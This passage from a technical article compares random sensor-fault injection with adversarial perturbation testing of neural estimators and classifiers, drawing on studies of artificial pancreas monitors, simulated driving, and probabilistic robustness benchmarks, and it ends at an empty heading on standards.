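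For a nonlinear classifier, the result requires the decision boundary, where the label changes, to be smooth and nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, at the point where the boundary curves most. For large m, this radius must be at least about 5d/m times the distance from the input to the boundary, or 500 times if m is 1 percent of d. The length is then at most 12.5 percent shorter or 45 percent longer than in the linear case.

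They checked the formula on three types of image classifier and three datasets. With m as low as 1 percent of d, the average length was never more than 10 percent above the prediction. They could not measure the curvature in so many dimensions, so they inspected two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which looked nearly flat except where several classes met. The experiments therefore support the formula more directly than they support the flatness condition.

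A network can be nearly linear in random directions but less so in the direction an attack uses. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that image classifiers were significantly less linear along the direction of the fast gradient sign method than along random directions. For such a network, a linear approximation may predict the effect of noise well but the effect of the worst perturbation badly.

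### What carries over to regression

The linear derivation is about an estimator, so the factor of √d applies directly to the error. The theorem for classifiers also applies once a failure criterion is defined. For example, counting a change of more than 2 degrees as a failure divides the inputs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and the boundary between them is where the estimate has changed by exactly 2 degrees. This boundary is flat for a linear estimator, so the factor of √(d/m) still holds.

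For a neural estimator, the boundary must again be nearly flat, and whether it is depends on how large a change in the output counts as failure. A change of 0.5 degrees may need only a small perturbation, over which the network behaves almost linearly. A change of 5 degrees needs a larger perturbation, so the boundary is further away and must be correspondingly flatter. Fawzi and colleagues tested image classifiers, so their results don't show whether an estimator's boundary is flat enough.

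A classifier's label also stays the same until the input crosses the decision boundary, but regression has no such natural margin, as *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) notes. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (Nguyen and Raff, 2018) called attacks on regression networks understudied, and *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) still described the networks' robustness as "scarcely investigated".

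### When an offset is the worst case

The contrast between random and worst-case errors depends on the random errors being independent, and many sensor faults produce errors that are not. If each of nine sensors has a constant offset over 50 time steps, nine numbers determine all 450 errors. The possible errors form a nine-dimensional subspace, and the formula would give a factor of √(450/9), or about 7, if the directions of that subspace were chosen at random. But constant offsets fix those directions, and a network may be especially sensitive to them or hardly respond to them.

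Two estimators each receive 50 temperature readings from each of nine sensors. The first averages all 450 readings. The second estimates the change in temperature by subtracting the average of the first 25 time steps from the average of the last 25. The table shows how each estimate responds to errors of the same length, 21.2 degrees. For noise, the figures are standard deviations.

| Error in the readings | Average temperature | Temperature change |
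|---|---|---|
| Independent noise of 1 degree on every reading | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| One spike of 21.2 degrees | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Offset of 3 degrees on one sensor | 0.33 | 0 |
| Offset of 1 degree on all sensors | 1.00 | 0 |
| Drift of 0.035 degrees per time step on all sensors | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Worst possible error of this length | 1.00 | 2.00 |

For the first estimator, an offset of 1 degree on all sensors does 21 times as much damage as the noise, and no error of the same length does more. A wrong reference voltage shared by all nine sensors could cause this offset without an attacker or a search. Even an offset on one sensor does seven times as much damage as the noise.

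For the second estimator, drift is more than nine times as harmful as noise. The worst possible error in its readings lowers all the early ones and raises all the late ones by 1 degree, which roughly resembles a drift. In this case, the tester would find a plausible fault by gradient search.

Franceschi and colleagues extend the theory to correlated Gaussian noise. In their formula, the factor of √d becomes

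‖w‖ / √(wᵀΣw),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, scaled so that its diagonal entries sum to 1. For the estimator that averages 450 readings, this gives the following results if every pair of errors has the same correlation:

| Correlation between errors | Worst case relative to random noise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 9.1 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 |

A correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a plot of two sensors, more than halves the gap between random and worst-case error. When the correlation is 1, all the readings share one random offset, so the random error is already in the worst direction.

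The same thing can happen in a classifier. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. The images with a vertical line are also very slightly brighter, so a linear classifier can sort them perfectly by adding up the brightness of all the pixels. The shortest perturbation that fools it darkens or brightens every pixel by the same amount. In images with 2,500 pixels, the change is only 0.2 percent of the brightness of the line. Random noise would have to be at least 15 times as long to change the label in 1 percent of cases, but a camera with a slightly wrong exposure setting could fool the classifier by accident.

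Brief steering errors in opposite directions also cancel out in a car's path, while persistent ones do not, so Ghalan and colleagues judge their networks by the average steering deviation along the road.

### When the fault lies outside the perturbation set

A stuck sensor can do more damage than the worst perturbation in an adversarial test because its error can exceed the test's limit. Suppose the estimator that averages nine sensors passes a test in which every reading may change by up to 1 percent of the sensor's range. The estimate then changes by at most 1 percent of the range. If one sensor sticks at the bottom of its range while the true value is in the middle, its readings are off by 50 percent of the range and the average by 50/9, or about 5.6 percent. Even a proof of robustness within the 1 percent limit would not cover this fault.

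Raising the limit to 50 percent would include the fault, but it would also allow all nine sensors to be wrong by 50 percent in the same direction. No estimator that depends on its sensors could pass such a test. The tester could instead allow one sensor to deliver any value in its range while the others stay correct. In this example, the worst case would again be about 5.6 percent.

A neural network's gradient at the healthy reading may also be a poor guide to its output far from that reading. If a network barely responds to temperature between 20 and 30 degrees, a search limited to small changes around 25 degrees will find nothing wrong. The estimate could still be badly wrong if the sensor sticks at −40 degrees.

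Ghalan and colleagues raise a similar objection to large norm limits for images. A limit large enough to include a night-time version of a clear daytime image also allows images that no camera could produce. They therefore rendered each scene twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun, and used the blends between the two images as the perturbation set. A number from 0 to 1 gives the strength of the disturbance, so at each position on the road the proof has to cover one unknown instead of thousands of pixel values.

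The greatest strength was not always the most harmful. The table shows the average steering deviation for a network trained only on clear images of a city road. A value of 1 is the largest deviation that the safety criterion allows.

| Condition | Deviation at full strength | Largest deviation | Strength at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 | 0.60 |

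In a linear estimator, the deviation would grow in proportion to the strength. A tester who calculated this network's deviation only at full strength would have passed it in both fog and low sun. In simulated driving, however, the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the peaks at intermediate strength, but they drove the laps at full strength, where the average deviation was within the limit. Averaging over the lap may have hidden larger errors on part of the road.

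A perturbation set can also be too large even when every image in it looks plausible. A second network, trained in all the conditions, stayed in its lane in fog and at night, but the proof did not certify it for either. The set allowed the strength of the disturbance to vary independently at each of 133 positions along the road, and some combinations pushed the average deviation about 20 percent over the limit, although no single strength applied to the whole road did. Whether this counts as a weakness depends on how much fog or darkness can vary along a road, which neither a search nor a proof can determine.

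## Experiments that compare random and adversarial perturbations

A short calculation gives the gap between the effects of random noise and the worst perturbation on a linear estimator, but for a trained neural network, testers have to measure it by applying both to the same network. Few published experiments do this, and most of those use classifiers. Many also change something else between the two tests, such as the size of the perturbation or the inputs it affects, so the gap they report is hard to interpret.

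### Safety monitors for an artificial pancreas

An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and tells a pump how much insulin to deliver. Some designs add a safety monitor, which blocks any command that is likely to lead to dangerously high or low glucose. *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh, 2022) tested neural networks as safety monitors. The networks use the sensor data and the insulin command to classify the command as safe or unsafe.

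The data came from two simulators, Glucosym and T1DS2013, each with a different insulin controller. The team ran 8,800 simulations on each, with 12.5 hours of simulated treatment per run, and collected 1.32 million samples per simulator. They compared a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no memory, with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the last 30 minutes of data in order. They also trained a second version of each network with a penalty for contradicting written safety rules. Under one rule, any command except stopping the insulin is unsafe when glucose is below 70.

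The table gives each monitor's F1 score on clean data. This score combines the precision and recall of the monitor's warnings, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

| Monitor | Glucosym | T1DS2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules alone | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| MLP | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| MLP trained with the rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| LSTM trained with the rules | 0.86 | 0.90 |

For the random test, the team added Gaussian noise to the sensor data at five levels, from 0.1 to 1 times the data's standard deviation. For the adversarial test, they used the fast gradient sign method to change every input by an amount ε between 0.01 and 0.2. In one example, the attack changed a monitor's output from "unsafe" with 93 percent confidence to "safe" with 99.98 percent confidence.

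On Glucosym, noise lowered the LSTM's F1 score by 36.8 percent and the MLP's by 9.1 percent, although the LSTM was better on clean data. On T1DS2013, the MLP's score rose as the noise grew. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the noise triggered extra warnings, which helped because this monitor had been missing many hazards. Its precision also fell, so the higher score doesn't mean the noise made it more reliable.

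The study's other measure is robustness error, the share of samples for which the perturbation changes the network's output. The ordinary networks had larger robustness errors under attack than under noise on both simulators. Training with the safety rules reduced the error by up to 22.2 percent on average for noise and up to 54.2 percent for attacks.

These results do not show how much damage comes from choosing the worst perturbation. The noise affected only the sensor data, while the attacks also changed the insulin command, which gave them an advantage. If ε is in the same units as the noise, the strongest attack was only a fifth as large as the strongest noise, which put the attacks at a disadvantage, and the two ranges overlap only between 0.1 and 0.2. The study provides no way to separate these two effects.

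The team also calculated attacks on a substitute network and applied them to the monitors. These attacks could change the same inputs as the direct attacks but were less closely fitted to the network under test. The ordinary LSTM's robustness error stayed below 0.23, about half its error under direct attack. If the perturbations were the same size, fitting them to the exact network roughly doubled the number of changed answers.

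Even this factor of two applies only to classifiers, because noise and attacks would each change close to 100 percent of an estimator's outputs.

### Attacks and faults in a simulated driving agent

*Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli, 2022) tested a network that drives a simulated car. The network takes a camera image, the car's speed and a route command such as "turn left", and predicts points for the car to drive through. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination in time without a collision.

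The team did 120 reference runs, 30 in each of four scenarios, and repeated them with four attacks on the camera images. In other runs, they injected faults by overwriting values inside the network with random numbers. The attacks and faults were active at every step of the simulation.

| Injection | Runs completed | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 of 120 | 19 |
| Attack: shifting and rotating the image | 97 of 120 | 18 |
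| Attack: HopSkipJump | 62 of 120 | 56 |
| Attack: NewtonFool | 20 of 120 | 99 |
| Attack: Basic Iterative Method | 0 of 120 | 120 |
| Fault: one neuron, values up to ±1,000 | 4 of 20 | 16 |
| Fault: one neuron, values up to ±10,000 | 0 of 20 | 20 |
| Fault: one neuron per layer, values up to ±50 | 5 of 20 | 14 |
| Fault: one neuron per layer, values up to ±100 | 0 of 20 | 20 |
| Fault: one weight, values up to ±1,000 | 16 of 20 | 3 |
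| Fault: one weight, values up to ±10,000 | 16 of 20 | 4 |

The Basic Iterative Method, which repeats small gradient steps, made the car turn right and crash at the start of every run. HopSkipJump, which needs only the network's outputs, left about half the runs without a failure by the team's criterion. But the car ignored 162 of 339 red lights in those runs, compared with 28 of 417 in the reference runs, so a stricter failure criterion would have shown much more damage.

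The attacks came from a software library for classifiers and searched for images that would change the predicted label, but the driving network predicts positions. They therefore may not have found the images that would make the car steer worst. The shifting and rotating attack could turn an image by up to 160 degrees, yet it had no visible effect on the driving. It was limited to one shift and one rotation, and it probably left most images unchanged.

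Like sensor faults, the faults are drawn at random, without a search for the most harmful one, and their effect depends on what the car does. But they alter the network itself, and no camera fault would set a single neuron to 10,000 without changing its neighbours. The camera failures that Ceccarelli and Secci injected in the same simulator would be a better comparison for the attacks.

The table also doesn't support a ranking of attacks against faults, because the fault runs have scenario names that do not appear among the reference runs and each scenario had only five repeats. Five failures in five runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 45 percent.

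*Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026), a study of robots that move according to camera images, comes closer to a matched comparison. It reports that blank camera frames in 2 of every 7 queries to the network reduced the success rate on one task from 100 to 51 percent. An attack on the same share of queries did about as much damage. Software can produce blank frames without an attacker, by filling in zeros when a camera responds too late. However, the study matched only how often the perturbations occurred, and a blank frame changes an image far more than a subtle attack does.

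### Probabilistic robustness

Machine-learning researchers have a measure for random perturbations that is close to coverage. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a network's output stays acceptable when the perturbation is a random draw from a stated distribution. For an input x and a perturbation δ from a distribution D(· | x),

PR(x) = P(f(x + δ) is acceptable).

The usual definition also limits δ to a maximum size γ. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, treats an output as acceptable if it matches the output for the clean input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compare the output with the true label instead. A fault injection tester makes the same choice when deciding whether to compare outputs with the reference run or the true value.

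An estimator needs an error limit τ. If y is the true value, then

PR(x) = P(|f(x + δ) − y| ≤ τ).

Averaging PR(x) over all operating conditions gives the network's overall probabilistic robustness. If the random perturbations are the errors that sensor faults cause, this average is the coverage, and

conditional failure probability = 1 − average PR(x).

The equation holds only if the perturbation distribution matches the fault model and both tests use the same failure criterion. For example, a sensor stuck at c adds an error δ = c − x, which depends on the true reading. The definition allows this dependence, but experiments often use the same noise for every input. The size limit γ must also be large enough to include the stuck sensor's error. The test should sample operating conditions as often as they occur when sensors fail, and if the criterion involves duration, x must be a whole run,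 not a single time window.

Zhao similarly advises engineers to base the distribution of perturbations on the conditions of use, their maximum size on the system's specifications, and the definition of a wrong output on failures of the whole system.

Probabilistic robustness and coverage can also differ because of the choice of test cases. Zhang and colleagues calculate probabilistic robustness only for inputs that the network gets right without a perturbation. Suppose an estimator is within its error limit in 95 percent of conditions with healthy sensors, and 90 percent of those estimates stay acceptable under a fault. Probabilistic robustness is then 90 percent by their rule, but coverage is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 percent, plus any cases where the fault corrects a bad estimate.

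Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Of the 15 entries in Zhao's table of evaluation methods, only one covers regression. Levene and Harris (2026) describe a more recent method for regression in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*. They add Gaussian noise to the test data many times and find the smallest bound θ such that the network's mean squared error stays below θ in 95 percent of the draws. An engineer could compare θ with an error requirement.

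Their two regression examples estimate cancer deaths from the calendar year and flu vaccination rates from a time index. Each has 31 data points and a single input, and they tested the networks on the training data. They describe these examples as a proof of concept. With one input, a perturbation can only go up or down, so the large gap between random and worst-case directions can't appear.

### Does adversarial training also help against random noise?

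PRBench is a benchmark of 229 image classifiers, covering seven datasets, ten network designs and 13 training methods. Some of the methods are forms of adversarial training, which searches for a harmful perturbation of each training image and trains the network on the perturbed image. Others use random perturbations. The benchmark tests every network with both attacks and random noise.

The table shows results, in percent, for ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks. The noise is uniform, and the limit on the change to each pixel is given as a fraction of the full brightness range. The networks were trained with perturbations of up to 0.03.

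| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness, noise up to 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness, noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 47.1 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 70.5 |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 83.8 | 46.3 | 99.6 | 94.9 |
| Hybrid | 86.4 | 44.0 | 99.7 | 95.5 |

The network trained with noise kept 99.1 percent of its correct answers under small random noise but failed completely under attack. Adversarial training improved both measures. Zhang and colleagues say it improves probabilistic robustness "for free" and suggest there may be little practical need for separate training methods aimed at random perturbations. The hybrid method searches for a wrong answer surrounded by the largest possible region of other wrong answers. It gave the best probabilistic robustness in the table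 but took 160 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 30 for adversarial training and 3 for uniform noise.

However, the probabilistic robustness figures leave out images that a network misclassifies without noise, and adversarial training made those errors much more common. Multiplying each figure by the network's accuracy on clean images gives the approximate share of all images that the network classifies correctly under noise. The table below adds a network trained with Gaussian noise.

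| Training | Correct with noise up to 0.03 | Correct with noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| Hybrid | 86.1% | 82.4% |

By this measure, which is closer to coverage, adversarial training was about nine percentage points worse than ordinary training under small noise. Under the largest noise, it was far better than ordinary training but only as good as Gaussian noise training. The improvement therefore has a drawback for a user who cares about every wrong answer, including those that occur without a perturbation.

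*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* provides a similar test for regression, comparing adversarial training with training on random noise and training on simulated sensor faults. The simulated faults used in training came from seven families that differ from the eight faults used for scoring. The score is the mean squared error under the most harmful type of fault, divided by the error on clean data. The table shows each method's average change in this ratio, as a range over three training runs. Negative values are improvements.

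| Data | Most harmful faults | Adversarial training | Random noise | Simulated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | Wrong values, mostly noise | −0.34 to −0.14 | −0.37 to −0.15 | −0.22 to +0.01 |
| Wind turbine power | Wrong values, mostly noise | −0.10 to −0.03 | −0.06 to −0.03 | −0.05 to +0.04 |
| Electricity transformer | Missing or stuck readings | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Road traffic | Missing or stuck readings | +0.01 to +0.02 | 0.00 to +0.01 | −0.04 to −0.01 |

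Adversarial training helped where noise was the main problem, but training with random noise helped about as much. On the traffic data, where missing and stuck readings did the most damage, adversarial training made the ratio slightly worse in all three runs, and only training with simulated faults consistently improved it. This is plausible because training on small changes to many readings does not prepare a network for readings that disappear. But the effects on the traffic data were small, and adversarial training still lowered the absolute error under faults in two of the three runs.

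### When nobody knows the perturbation distribution

Probabilistic robustness depends on a distribution that testers of sensors seldom know. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, propose using the lowest value over a whole set of possible distributions:

NPPR(x) = the minimum of P(f(x + δ) is acceptable) over all distributions in the set.

The result can't be higher than the probabilistic robustness for any single distribution in the set. It can't be lower than the result of a perfect worst-case test with the same size limit. If the set contains every possible distribution, the result equals that of the worst-case test, because one of those distributions always produces the worst perturbation.

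For sensor faults, the set could reflect how much engineers know about fault frequencies. In the invented campaign used earlier to explain weighting, coverage was 99 percent for offsets, 90 percent for drifts and 50 percent for stuck values. If engineers know only that at most 30 percent of faults are stuck values, the worst mixture has 30 percent stuck values and 70 percent drifts. The lowest possible coverage is 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.90, or 78 percent. The forecasting benchmark similarly averages over severity for each type of fault and reports the worst type.

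Wang and colleagues do not start with a list of faults. They train a small network to produce a distribution of perturbations that makes an image classifier fail as often as possible:

1. The small network outputs the settings of a Gaussian mixture, a weighted combination of several normal distributions.
2. The software draws perturbations from this mixture on a coarse grid, enlarges them smoothly to the size of the image and keeps every change within the limit.
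3. Training adjusts the settings to reduce the classifier's margin, which is the gap between its score for the correct label and its highest score for a wrong one.
4. The tester draws new perturbations from the finished distribution, applies them to test images and counts how often the label stays correct.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers that survived for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The size limits are in brightness levels out of 255.

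| Perturbations | Up to 4 levels | Up to 8 levels | Up to 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.7 | 99.3 | 97.3 |
| Learned, same distribution for every image | 97.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 |
| Learned, depends on the correct label | 95.6 | 86.5 | 64.9 |
| Learned, depends on the image | 98.7 | 95.0 | 84.2 |
| Learned, depends on both | 96.8 | 91.0 | 76.3 |
| Gradient search, ten steps | 34.9 | 6.3 | 0.1 |

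At the largest limit, uniform noise changed about 3 percent of the correct answers, while a single learned distribution for all images changed about 27 percent. The smooth enlargement probably explains part of the difference, because it gives neighbouring pixels similar errors, which cancel less than independent errors do. Gradient search was still far more damaging because it could choose a separate perturbation for each image.

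The estimates are conservative compared with uniform noise, but they are not guaranteed lower bounds. Letting the noise distribution depend on the image can't raise the true minimum, because the distribution could still be the same for every image. Yet the estimate was 84.2 percent with image-dependent distributions and 73.3 percent with a single distribution for all images. Training evidently did not find the most harmful distribution in every case, so the true minimum may be lower than the estimate. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that limiting the mixture to a few normal distributions can leave a gap between the estimate and the true minimum.

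### Designing a fair comparison

To isolate the effect of choosing the worst-case perturbation, a tester should change only how the perturbation is chosen. The random and adversarial tests should therefore use the same trained network, not just the same architecture. In the forecasting benchmark, three training runs of one architecture had nearly the same error on clean air-quality data, but the most harmful fault multiplied that error by about 1.4, 3.5 and 1.3.

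Noise and attacks should affect the same channels, but in the artificial pancreas study they did not. For time series, a corrupted reading should also have the same value in every window that includes it. An estimator that processes overlapping windows uses the same reading several times, and *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that existing attacks may change it differently in each window. No sensor could produce such a signal, because it would have to report different values for the same moment.

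The operating points must match too, including when the perturbation starts. The attack in *INTARG* (2026) targets power forecasts and selects which time steps to corrupt. The study compares it with another attack at about the same attack rate, but a selective attack can still gain an advantage from its timing. A tester who wants to measure only the effect of the perturbation's shape should fix the times in advance for both tests.

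The failure criterion should also guide the search. If a failure is an error above 2 degrees for more than 1 second, an attack that maximizes momentary error may find a harmless spike and miss a smaller, longer error. The driving study had a more serious mismatch, since its attacks were designed to change the label, but its criterion was whether the car arrived safely.

Matching the size of random and adversarial perturbations takes the most care. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, argue that a single norm is not enough for time series, so they limit both the share of time steps that an attack may change and the size of each change. Under a single norm, one large spike could count as equal to a slight offset on hundreds of readings.

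With these conditions fixed, the tester can compare noise, random faults, the worst fault and the worst perturbation of any shape. The following example uses the previous section's estimator, which calculates a temperature change from 450 readings. Every perturbation has a Euclidean length of 21.2 degrees. The random fault is equally likely to be a spike, an offset on one sensor, an offset on all sensors or a drift on all sensors. An error above 0.5 degrees counts as a failure.

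| Perturbation | Error in the estimate | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.09 degrees (standard deviation) | About one in nine million |
| Random fault | 0.24 degrees (average) | 25% |
| Worst of the four faults (drift) | 0.88 degrees | 100% |
| Worst perturbation of any shape | 2.00 degrees | 100% |

The worst perturbation does 21 times as much damage as noise. The two middle rows show that much of this gap comes from the shape of the error, since the worst perturbation does only about 2.3 times as much damage as a drift that a real fault could cause.

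The tester also has to make sure that the search is strong enough, because a weak search would make the worst case look too similar to random faults. In *Median Temporal Ensembling*, one attack reduced a robot's success rate to 18.5 percent, and the same attack with a larger step size reduced it to 2.5 percent. Using several starting points and step sizes helps to avoid a weak search. The number of draws also matters in the random tests, because the largest error found tends to grow with more draws. A failure probability with a confidence interval, or a fixed percentile of the error, is therefore better to report than the largest error alone.

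Comparing random and adversarial perturbations of equal size helps isolate the effect of choosing the worst case, but real faults vary in size. A stuck sensor may be wrong by half its range, and scaling that error down to match an attack removes much of what makes the fault dangerous. The tester should therefore also inject faults at their natural sizes and report those results separately.

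## Whether one test can replace the other

An engineer with a good result from one test may want to skip the other to save time and money. Two logically valid arguments could justify this, but their premises are often false for neural estimators. One is that a proved worst-case bound makes fault injection unnecessary, and the other is that a clean injection campaign makes adversarial testing unnecessary.

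### From a proved bound to no fault injection

Suppose a proof shows that no perturbation in a set S can push an estimator's error above 2 degrees. Skipping fault injection then requires three premises:

1. Every relevant sensor fault changes the readings in a way that S allows.
2. The bound holds at every operating point where such a fault can occur.
3. The error that the proof bounds is what determines whether harm follows.

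If all three are true, a campaign will find no failures, however many faults it injects.

Testers can check the premise about S one fault at a time. For example, suppose a thermometer has a range of 0 to 100 degrees and measures a temperature that never changes faster than 0.5 degrees per second. In S, each reading can change by up to 1 degree.

| Fault | Largest change to a reading | Inside S? |
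|---|---|---|
| Offset | The offset itself | Up to 1 degree |
| Gain error | A percentage of the reading | Up to 1 percent |
| Drift of 0.1 degrees per month | 0.1 degrees × months since calibration | For ten months |
| Delay | 0.5 degrees × seconds of delay | Up to 2 seconds |
| Stuck at the last good reading | 0.5 degrees × seconds stuck | For 2 seconds |
| Stuck at the bottom of the range | 100 degrees | Only if the true value is below 1 degree |
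| Null output | Depends on the value that software supplies | Usually not |

A null output is a simple counterexample to the argument. At a fixed speed, an aircraft's angle of attack is roughly proportional to its load factor n_z, so a simple estimator might return 5·n_z degrees. In level flight n_z is 1 and the estimate is 5 degrees, which we assume is correct. If S allows an error of up to 0.05 in n_z, the estimate can be wrong by at most 0.25 degrees. If the accelerometer's data link fails and the software supplies a zero, the estimate falls to 0 degrees, an error 20 times the proved bound. The proof is still correct because it covers only errors in n_z of up to 0.05. The dead accelerometers that Brandl and colleagues simulated caused errors of a similar size to the one in this example.

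Supplying the last good reading instead only delays the problem. If the pilot pulls up until n_z is 1.5, the true angle is 7.5 degrees, but the estimate is still 5 degrees. Other software forwards NaN ("not a number"), which a proof about ranges of ordinary numbers does not cover.

The premise about operating points can fail too. Many proofs cover only inputs close to chosen ones, so a proof at 10,000 recorded moments of flight does not cover a manoeuvre missing from the recordings. Engineers also know the true angle only at the recorded moments. At other moments, a proof can bound how far a perturbation moves the estimate, but not the estimate's error before the perturbation.

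Finally, the bounded error may be the wrong quantity. A constant error of 1.9 degrees is within a limit of 2 degrees, but it could still do harm if a controller acts on it for a whole flight. A proof about the network also doesn't cover the alarm or the switch to a backup. Fault injection can test safety measures that normal operation never triggers, which *Virtualized Fault Injection Methods in the Context of the ISO 26262 Standard* gives as a reason to use it.

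The argument does hold when engineers derive S from the fault list and can prove the bound everywhere. For example, if one of three thermometers delivers an arbitrary number, the median still lies between the two healthy readings, at any temperature. No single injected fault can push the median further from the truth than the worse of the two healthy readings, so a large injection campaign would be wasted effort. A few injected faults are still useful for checking that the code computes the median correctly.

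A proof for a neural estimator could similarly let one channel take any value in its range while the others stay healthy. This is more practical for a network with nine inputs than for one with 192,000, because bounds over large input regions tend to be loose. A narrower claim that covers only sensor noise is easier to support. The fuel-injection estimator described earlier had perturbation limits based on measured sensor noise, so a proof within those limits would remove the need to inject the same noise, but dead-sensor faults would still need to be injected.

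### From a clean campaign to no adversarial testing

Now suppose that a campaign injects 3,000 random sensor faults and none of them causes a failure. Skipping adversarial testing requires a different set of premises:

1. No capable attacker will try to alter the sensor signals.
2. The injected faults match real ones in type, proportion and operating conditions.
3. The rate of undetected failures that the campaign cannot rule out is tolerable.

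The premise about attackers concerns people, so no number of injected faults can support it. A linear estimator shows what can go wrong if the premise is false. The estimator calculates an angle between 0 and 9 degrees from the readings of nine vibration sensors over 50 time steps. The readings range from −50 to 50 units, and each of the 450 weights has a magnitude of 0.02 degrees per unit. Every sensor has 25 positive and 25 negative weights in an irregular order, and supplies a ninth of the estimate. An error above 2 degrees counts as a failure.

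| Change to the readings | Error in the angle |
|---|---|
| Offset of 10 units on one sensor | 0 |
| One sensor stuck at any value | At most 1 degree |
| Errors of 0.5 units on every reading, with random signs | 0.21 degrees (standard deviation) |
| Changes of 0.5 units on every reading, each with the sign of its weight | 4.5 degrees |

The offset cancels because each sensor's weights add up to zero. For the same reason, a stuck sensor contributes nothing, and the estimate loses at most 1 degree. Random errors of 0.5 units would cause a failure less than once in 10²⁰ trials. A fault injection campaign with these faults would therefore find no failures. But an attacker could cause an error of more than twice the limit by changing each reading by 0.5 percent of the sensor's range. An attacker who controlled only one sensor could cause an error that large with changes of 4.5 units.

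This attacker needs to know the signs of the weights, or at least guess most of them. Keeping the network secret is only a partial defence, because attacks calculated on a substitute network can still work, as they did in the artificial pancreas study.

Even without an attacker, a random injection campaign that finds no failures doesn't show that no dangerous fault exists. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu with DriveFI, which searches for the most harmful faults and situations. It found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none. Random injection may have missed these faults because they were so rare, and faults that rare would add little to a failure rate. But the random campaign would not have helped an engineer remove them from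 the design.

Whether the remaining risk is tolerable depends on the application. After 3,000 fault-injection runs without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one fault in 1,000 leads to failure. If faults occur once in 1,000 hours, the system could still fail almost once per million hours, which may be acceptable for a fuel gauge but not for flight control.

The premise also concerns undetected failures, so the records must show what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, 50,000 decisions include two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", assessors could not tell how many of the four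 were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

An intervention can also be hard to classify, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. Fault injection in a simulator makes this easier, since the tester can repeat the same run with the monitor switched off.

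The argument for skipping adversarial tests is reasonable for an instrument like the wind-tunnel angle estimator if its sensors are wired directly to a computer in a locked laboratory. Few people could alter the signals, none of them would gain much, and a wrong angle might only mean repeating an experiment. Engineers would still need a realistic list of faults to inject, and they would have to reconsider skipping adversarial tests if they later connected the system to a network or used the estimate to control a vehicle.

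### Consequences for design

Redundant sensors work well against independent faults, and the median of three readings tolerates a fault in any one sensor. But an attacker who controls a shared data link can alter all three readings as easily as one. Adding 3 degrees to every reading shifts the median by 3 degrees and leaves the differences between sensors unchanged, so an alarm that compares them would not sound. A shared calibration error would have the same effect. Separate wiring and different measurement principles make both problems less likely.

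A range check stops a reading of −40 degrees in a warm room, but not a change of half a unit on every channel. It can also miss a null output encoded as NaN. If the check rejects readings below a lower limit or above an upper one, NaN reaches the network because both comparisons are false. Injecting a null output at the sensor would reveal this mistake, but a proof about the network alone would not.

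Adversarial training has similar gaps. In the forecasting benchmark, it did not make networks less sensitive to missing or stuck readings, and a simple example suggests why. One estimator reads a single thermometer and another averages nine. If every reading can change by up to 1 degree, the worst error is 1 degree for both, so adversarial training gives no reason to prefer the average. But if one thermometer reads zero when the true temperature is 50 degrees, the first estimate is wrong by 50 degrees and the second by about 5.6.

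Training with randomly blanked channels encourages a network to rely on several sensors rather than just one. But in this example, the worst error from small coordinated changes would still be 1 degree.

Engineers may therefore need separate defences. A cryptographic signature on each sensor message lets the receiver reject data that someone altered in transit. It does not catch wrong readings from a worn sensor or from a thermometer that an attacker has heated, because those readings carry valid signatures. When a sensor's signal is missing, a backup estimator that does not use that sensor helps, provided the system detects the loss.

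### What standards and law ask for

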